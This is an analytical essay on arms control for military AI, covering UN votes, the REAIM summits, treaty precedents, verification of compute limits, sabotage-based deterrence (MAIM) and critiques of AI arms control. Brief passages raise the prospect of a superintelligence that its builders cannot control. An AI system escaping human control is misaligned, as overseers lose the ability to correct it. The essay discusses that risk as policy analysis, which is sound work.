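On 29 October 2026, less than three weeks before the review conference, 163 countries voted in favour. Support has been broad from the start but has not grown. Opponents were few, but they included states whose participation matters most. The United Nations recorded that India and Russia voted against the first resolution, while China and Israel abstained. India switched to abstaining in 2024. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states also abstained that year, according to Human Rights Watch (2024),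 so the doubts extended beyond the largest military powers and their clients.

In November 2025 the same committee approved two wider resolutions, one on military AI in general by 166 votes to 5 and one on AI in nuclear command by 115 to 8, with 44 countries abstaining on the latter. The United States and Russia opposed both, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A vote against the nuclear resolution suggests that a government is reluctant to let other countries examine how it runs its nuclear forces, but does not prove that it wants machines to launch nuclear weapons.

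Broader talks on military AI, held in Geneva in 2026, also produced no agreement. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported that the options ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia opposed any binding measure.

### The summits on responsible military AI

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate process called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). Its summits cover all military AI, including the decision-support systems that the CCW talks leave out. A government that dislikes a summit declaration can decline to endorse it but cannot block it.

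| Summit | Document | States endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, 40 by later counts | No | No |

At The Hague, governments did little more than agree that the subject was important. In Seoul they went further and endorsed human control over decisions about nuclear weapons. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the Seoul document. The principles agreed in A Coruña were more concrete still, covering human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows.

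Of the 85 countries that attended, only 35 endorsed these principles before the summit closed. They included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. Later counts of 40 include countries that added their names afterwards, but even 40 is about a third fewer than in Seoul. The most important loss was the United States, which had endorsed both earlier documents. Delegates told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and Europe had also made other governments hesitate.

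Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said at the summit that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved ahead. This describes a promise to slow down targeting or give up autonomous weapons, since a state that kept such a promise alone might put itself at a disadvantage. But it fits much of the A Coruña document poorly, because an army gains from testing its software and training its officers whatever its enemy does. Governments that refused to endorse even these principles probably had other reasons, such as dislike of international oversight or fear that a voluntary text would lead to a binding one.

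At the Hague summit, the United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its supporters, more than 50 states by the end of 2024, agree to review weapons for legality, test systems throughout their lives, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither China nor Russia joined. An early version also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the final version of November 2023 left this out.

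Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 shows how little such a declaration constrains a later government. The declaration commits its supporters to rigorous testing, but Hegseth treated such testing as an obstacle to speed, and he did not have to withdraw from anything first. The declaration may still have helped some smaller armed forces write their policies.

### A treaty without the military powers

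Governments frustrated with the CCW have negotiated treaties outside it before. In 1996 its parties tightened their rules on landmines but would not ban them. Canada then invited willing states to write a ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway began a similar effort, the Oslo Process, after the CCW failed to act in 2006 on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. It led to a ban within two years. Both treaties came about quickly because states that opposed a ban could not block it, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel joined neither.

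Even so, the mine ban had considerable influence. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The number of countries that make mines has fallen from more than 50 to about a dozen, and legal trade in them has almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about 10 a day in 2013, though clearance work and the end of several wars also contributed. Casualties have risen since then.

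The effect on states outside the treaties is more mixed. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the ban can't explain that decision. Stigma probably did affect American industry. Textron, the last American company to make cluster bombs, stopped in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate. But when Ukraine ran short of ammunition, the United States sent it cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Russia has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine. A ban seems to make outsiders more reluctant to use a weapon when they have little need of it, but to restrain them much less once they are fighting a major war.

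Fear of Russia has also led countries to leave weapons treaties. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave the mine ban, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. All five border Russia, which never gave up mines, and their governments argued that they needed a weapon that might slow an invasion. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in both treaties. Ukraine told the other members that it was suspending the mine ban, although the treaty does not provide for suspension or let a country at war complete a withdrawal.

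This is the race argument applied to a weapon that is more than a century old. The five governments accepted restraint when an attack seemed unlikely and abandoned it once an attack seemed possible. All except Finland had abstained in the 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, so those four may also be hard to recruit for a new ban. All five governments did at least give the six months' notice that the treaty requires, which is more warning than a secret violation would have given.

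Some of these difficulties would be worse for a separate treaty on autonomous weapons. A mine leaves fragments and a recognisable wound, and campaigners could show the public who had laid it. An autonomous drone may leave the same wreckage as one with a human pilot, so it would be harder to shame a state outside the treaty. Armies already doubted the value of mines when the ban came, while many now see autonomy as essential.

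Such a treaty could still affect companies and allies. If Germany joined, for example, the drone plant it hosts for Ukraine could not legally make a prohibited weapon, and German banks might refuse to finance such weapons elsewhere. The treaty could also settle what counts as adequate human control, at least among its members. Russia's delegate told the September meeting that moving the subject to another forum would be "counterproductive", and India's delegate warned against parallel sets of rules. These objections suggest that both governments think a separate treaty could matter.

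Some supporters of binding rules are also wary of moving negotiations out of the CCW. South Africa wants negotiations but cautioned that separate forums could deepen the divisions between states. The General Assembly is a possible compromise. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. China joined the treaty seven years later, but Russia has not joined.

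Løvold argues that states serious about regulation must now look outside the CCW. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, expects them to wait. He told Deen that a new Oslo Process would depend on what the expert group achieves by 2028 and on whether the majority is then willing to leave. During those two years, threatening to leave may help these states more than leaving at once, if Russia and the United States believe the threat.

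## Proposals for a binding agreement and how it could be checked

While the expert group in Geneva works on its draft, researchers and campaigners have proposed rules for autonomous weapons and other kinds of military AI. Lamberth and Scharre argue that the success of arms control depends on whether states want the limit (desirability) and whether they could make it work (feasibility). These two criteria offer a way to judge which proposals might last.

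The desirability of arms control depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its "horribleness", which includes needless suffering, indiscriminate harm and danger to political stability. Military value usually counts for more. Most states have given up chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because they are more useful. But Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, think it is too simple to conclude that states never restrain a useful weapon.

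The feasibility of a binding agreement depends on four conditions. First, the rule has to draw a clear line, so "no gas" works better than "no gas near civilians". Second, states have to be able to avoid breaking it by accident. In August 1940, German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler launched the Blitz, and the two countries' restraint about bombing cities collapsed. Third, each side has to be able to check that the other is complying. Fourth, an agreement that needs fewer states is more likely to succeed.

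### Three possible rules

Applied to three rules that people have proposed for AI, these criteria give roughly the following results.

| | Humans decide on nuclear launch | No autonomous weapons aimed at people | A cap on the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value given up | Little for most nuclear states | Considerable, and growing | Possibly enormous |
| Horror of what it prevents | Extreme | High, though piloted drones also hunt people | Extreme or slight, depending on whom one believes about superintelligence |
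| Clear line | Yes for the launch order, no for warnings and advice | Only if states agree on what human control means | Yes, but the number goes out of date |
| Ability to comply | Good | Doubtful if the software mistakes people for equipment | Good, if governments can control their companies |
| Ability to check | Very poor | Poor | Fair |
| States needed | Nine | Dozens | Two to start with, then every state with enough chips |

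The nuclear rule is promising even though nobody could verify compliance, because most governments have their own reasons to keep it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements may be easier to reach where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than elsewhere in either field. American and Chinese security experts have proposed building on the Biden–Xi promise of 2024, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). But Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear state would comply. Diplomacy has been slow too. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators deleted every reference to AI from a draft, which then failed.

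A ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people is hard to define, because a drone that attacks only trucks will still kill their drivers. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers avoided a similar difficulty by prohibiting lasers designed to blind people, whatever their power. Negotiators could copy that wording for autonomous weapons designed to find and attack people, but the design of such weapons is mostly in their software, which outsiders can't see.

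A cap on the largest models would be the easiest of the three to check, but it would not cover the small programs in Ukraine's drones. Gupta and Reddie warn that limits on computing power can also restrict large models with no military purpose, and that governments change such limits easily. In January 2025 the United States adopted export rules based largely on computing power, and within four months it announced it would withdraw them.

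### When inspection makes a state less safe

Checking compliance can expose a state to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model state A inspecting state B. A has to see enough that B expects to be caught if it cheats. But if A sees too much, it may do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned to attack or out-arm B. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection deters B from cheating without giving A a reason to break the agreement.

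In the earlier example, honest restraint was worth 3 and inspectors needed at least a 50 percent chance of detecting cheating. Suppose that turning on B would be worth 2 to A if A had learned nothing, and 2 + kd if A's inspectors had a chance d of detecting cheating, where k measures how many other secrets the inspectors see along the way. A keeps the agreement as long as 2 + kd is no more than 3, so d can be at most 1/k. If k is 1.25, any detection chance between 50 and 80 percent works. If k is 4, B is safe only when the chance is 25 percent or less, which is too low to stop B from cheating.

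Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspection revealed only whether B was arming, an agreement would always be possible, however tempted B was to cheat. This is more hopeful than the earlier example, in which a large enough head start made cheating worthwhile even if inspectors always caught it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the states can also bargain over other disputes, so A can reward B for complying.

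States sometimes resist arms inspections because they fear an adversary will exploit what inspectors learn. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it continued to obstruct inspectors because it believed the United States would use their access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits without them. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards.

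The risk that inspections expose secrets may be especially serious for military AI. An inspector who could study the software that recognises tanks might work out which paint would fool it. A data centre can hold commercial secrets and intelligence work alongside the training run that inspectors came to check. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that better AI could make the problem worse, because an inspecting state could feed harmless-looking records of chip use into its own models and infer how fast its rival could mobilise. The rival would then release less data, which would lead the inspecting state to trust it less and ask for more data.

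Daley proposes "filterability", which means designing inspection equipment so that it passes on only the answer the treaty requires and the inspected state can confirm that it passes on nothing else. Nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

The members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention avoided this problem by not requiring inspections. They promised never to develop, make or keep germs and toxins as weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they had little military use.

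The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its bioweapons programme. From the early 1970s it ran much of the work through Biopreparat, officially a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, which turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Much better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

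Legal duty clearly did not stop the Soviet Union from cheating, and fear of retaliation could do little while nobody could prove a violation. Secrecy may also have misled the Soviets about American compliance. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, later said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating an inspection system in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger commercial and defence secrets. Biology is also hard to inspect because, as Daley notes, a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Military AI is hard to inspect for the same reason, and states are more tempted to cheat because it has greater military value than biological weapons.

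### Checking limits on large models

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how states use large numbers of AI chips. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence gathering. The table groups these methods more broadly and adds weapons inspections.

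| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Advanced chips that go missing after they leave the factory | Ordinary chips, older stocks, copies of finished models |
| Monitoring data centres | Large sites and unexplained activity in them | Small or scattered sites |
| Checking records of training runs | A run that is larger than declared or uses different code | Runs on hidden chips, gains from better methods |
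| Inspecting weapons and test logs | Banned software on the weapon that day | Later updates, a second set of logs |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects of any kind | Small, loyal or frightened teams |
| Intelligence | Undeclared sites, purchases and plans | Whatever a state hides well |

Chips are the natural place to start verification, because few companies can make the most advanced ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Inspectors would record each chip at the factory and later confirm that it was where its owner said. They would have more trouble tracking chips sold before the recording began.

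The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid training a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Nobody outside monitored sites could gather computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 would need about five years to reach the training limit, while 10,000 would need about three days. Inspectors could therefore ignore small groups of chips but would have to catch a large secret run very quickly.

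A violator might link many small groups of chips. A hundred groups of 16 chips could reach the limit in about 18 days if they lost no time exchanging data. In practice they would lose some, though better methods could reduce the loss. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore suggests that an agreement might also have to ban research into training models across scattered sites. Such a ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a researcher can work out a better method on a whiteboard.

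Inspectors could check a developer's account of a declared training run by repeating parts of the run. The developer would keep the code, the data and copies of the model from various stages. Inspectors would pick some stages at random, rerun them on a computer that both sides trusted, and compare the results. If 20 of the 1,000 stages in a record were false, rerunning 50 would catch at least one false stage about 65 percent of the time, and rerunning 100 would do so about 88 percent of the time. Power meters could reveal whether the site did more work than the developer declared.

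These methods check how much computing a state uses, not what its AI can do. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance at recognising images halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a training run that just met the limit three years from now would perform as well as one 16 times as large today. Some models also perform better when they do more computing after training. Once a model exists, a state can copy it and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train.

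Baker and colleagues are optimistic that states could eventually verify limits on large models, but they think cheats could get around the verification equipment until engineers solve several problems. One is that a chip's supplier might tamper with its security features. China, for example, would have little reason to trust features that an American company had designed.

### Checking weapons and their software

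Inspecting a drone is much less useful than inspecting a missile silo. Turning one of Ukraine's AI-guided drones into an autonomous weapon might take only an update that lets the software, rather than the pilot, mark the target. The army could install that update the day after an inspector correctly reported that the drone needed a pilot.

Lamberth and Scharre suggest two technical answers. A monitoring device could alert inspectors whenever the software changed, or the manufacturer could store the permitted program in hardware that nobody can rewrite. Both have serious drawbacks. A harmless update just before a war could look like a violation, and a drone with fixed software could not adapt to new jamming, as Ukrainian and Russian drones constantly have to.

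Inspectors could also look for clues in test logs. An army needs to test an autonomous weapon before relying on it, and a series of flights in which no pilot marked a target would be suspicious. But the army could keep those flights out of the official log or do much of the testing in simulation. During a war it could test the weapon on the enemy, as Russia has probably done with the V2U.

Another option is to ban something inspectors can see. The INF Treaty banned whole classes of missile, including those without nuclear warheads, because inspectors could tell a missile's range more easily than what it carried. States that fear swarms of small drones hunting people could likewise ban all small armed drones, with or without AI. Inspectors could check that rule more easily than a ban on only those with AI, but Ukraine, which depends on small armed drones, would not accept it.

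States can also regulate behaviour that others can see. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships from provoking each other at sea, and Lamberth and Scharre propose similar rules for autonomous vessels. A captain could see whether an uncrewed boat kept its distance without knowing how its software worked, but decision-support systems have no comparable behaviour for other states to observe.

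People are therefore the main source of information about software. If each of 1,000 people on a secret project had a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one of them did. The Soviet programme had far more people than that and still kept most of its secrets for over 15 years. Staff who fear prison, or who believe the enemy is cheating too, are much less likely to talk than those in this example.

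### Treaties, warnings and early restraint

Scher and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose the most ambitious treaty. They want to prevent superintelligence because they believe nobody knows how to control it. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tracked chips, approved medium-sized training runs and restricted dangerous research. The coalition would pressure countries that stayed out, first with measures such as sanctions and, if necessary, by disrupting their projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by the two countries alone might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

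The proposal acknowledges several drawbacks. The world would lose useful AI, inspections might leak secrets, and the United States would give up its lead. It also acknowledges that the political will does not exist yet. The agreement would preserve access to existing AI, and Ukraine's guidance programs are much too small to need approval, so the treaty would prevent very little of the harm that military AI does now.

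Daley describes a weaker bargain that Washington and Beijing might find easier to accept. Each would announce its largest training runs and let the other monitor them, but neither would have to stop them. This would reduce the risk of a sudden surprise. The bargain suits states that expect any lead to be short, because a state that expected a lasting advantage would want to keep its progress secret. The two governments could discuss this in the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" they agreed on in September (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

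Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help lead the work on verification, because diplomats cannot write a rule about dangerous behaviour in a model until somebody can measure it. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing methods that diplomats later built into the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley cites the group as proof that technical work can come before political agreement, but adds that AI is advancing too fast for a 20-year wait.

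Others hope to act before armies come to depend on a technology. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes a meeting in April 2026 at which more than 100 people from governments, universities and AI companies discussed AI's effect on nuclear and biological weapons. The organisers later published seven principles, including that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay under meaningful human control. They plan a second meeting for April 2027.

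The 1899 ban on gas gives some support to this approach. Shaw and colleagues rely heavily on AI companies, several of which have endorsed the process. Companies can decide which models to release, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that they can't set limits for a government with other suppliers.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, they would sabotage its project, perhaps starting with secret interference, then moving to open cyberattacks and finally bombing its data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to seek such dominance. The paper proposes making the arrangement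 more stable through espionage, inspections and switches that let several states shut a project down together.

This kind of deterrence needs much of the same information as a treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that states would have to agree on which activities would trigger sabotage, be able to detect them, and convince each other that they would carry out the sabotage. Security at the AI projects would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in rival governments. No company could aim for that, and a state that wanted to escape the threat would improve its security.

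The analogy with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while governments may disagree about whether a large training run is meant to achieve dominance or produce a new chatbot. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A leader who had never heard of the idea might treat the bombing of a data centre as an ordinary act of war. They also expect MAIM to work only temporarily, because better chips and methods would make dangerous projects smaller and harder to find.

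### The case against AI arms control

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States should refuse any such agreement because they expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They compare this to Germany's rearmament after the First World War, which violated the Treaty of Versailles, and to Soviet violations during the Cold War.

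They also think that even an honest agreement would favour China. China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so a rule that slowed everyone down would help it catch up. They consider verification close to impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They would rather keep chips, software and expertise away from China and its partners while the United States moves as fast as it can. Hochberg has founded four semiconductor companies and has an obvious interest in the industry's success, but the argument deserves an answer on its merits.

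The Soviet biological weapons programme supports the argument that states will cheat, but it also supports inspection, since the Biological Weapons Convention had none. The INF Treaty did have inspectors, who watched the Soviet Union destroy its missiles. The United States later accused Russia of building a new missile that broke the treaty, but Russia tested it after inspections had ended in 2001. These cases show that a rival's willingness to cheat need not rule out an agreement, though they don't prove that inspectors could do as well with AI.

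Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, export controls, also depends on tracking chips. They report that Singapore charged three men in a case about AI servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and that at least 11 Chinese organisations sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. If governments cannot track chips well enough for a treaty, they will have trouble enforcing export controls too. However, a leak would do less damage under export controls than under a treaty, because the United States would not have stopped its own AI work.

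On the American lead, Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States might lose the race, that racing could start a war, and that the winner might lose control of what it had built. They also see little sign so far that China is determined to race to superintelligence. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on the most important technology will last five to ten years. If that hold is temporary, the United States could negotiate better terms now than after losing it. American officials faced a similar choice in 1946 and overestimated how much time they had.

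Their hardest argument to answer concerns enforcement. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did little about it. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if its members had not decided in advance how to respond to violations, and they would have very little time to act. Daley similarly argues that inspectors prevent nothing if they discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model.

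These arguments apply mainly to a broad limit on AI, where the United States would give up something valuable and China might not. They are weak objections to a rule that humans must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. If China secretly broke that rule, the United States would be in more danger, but automating American launches in response would only add a second system that could start a war by mistake.
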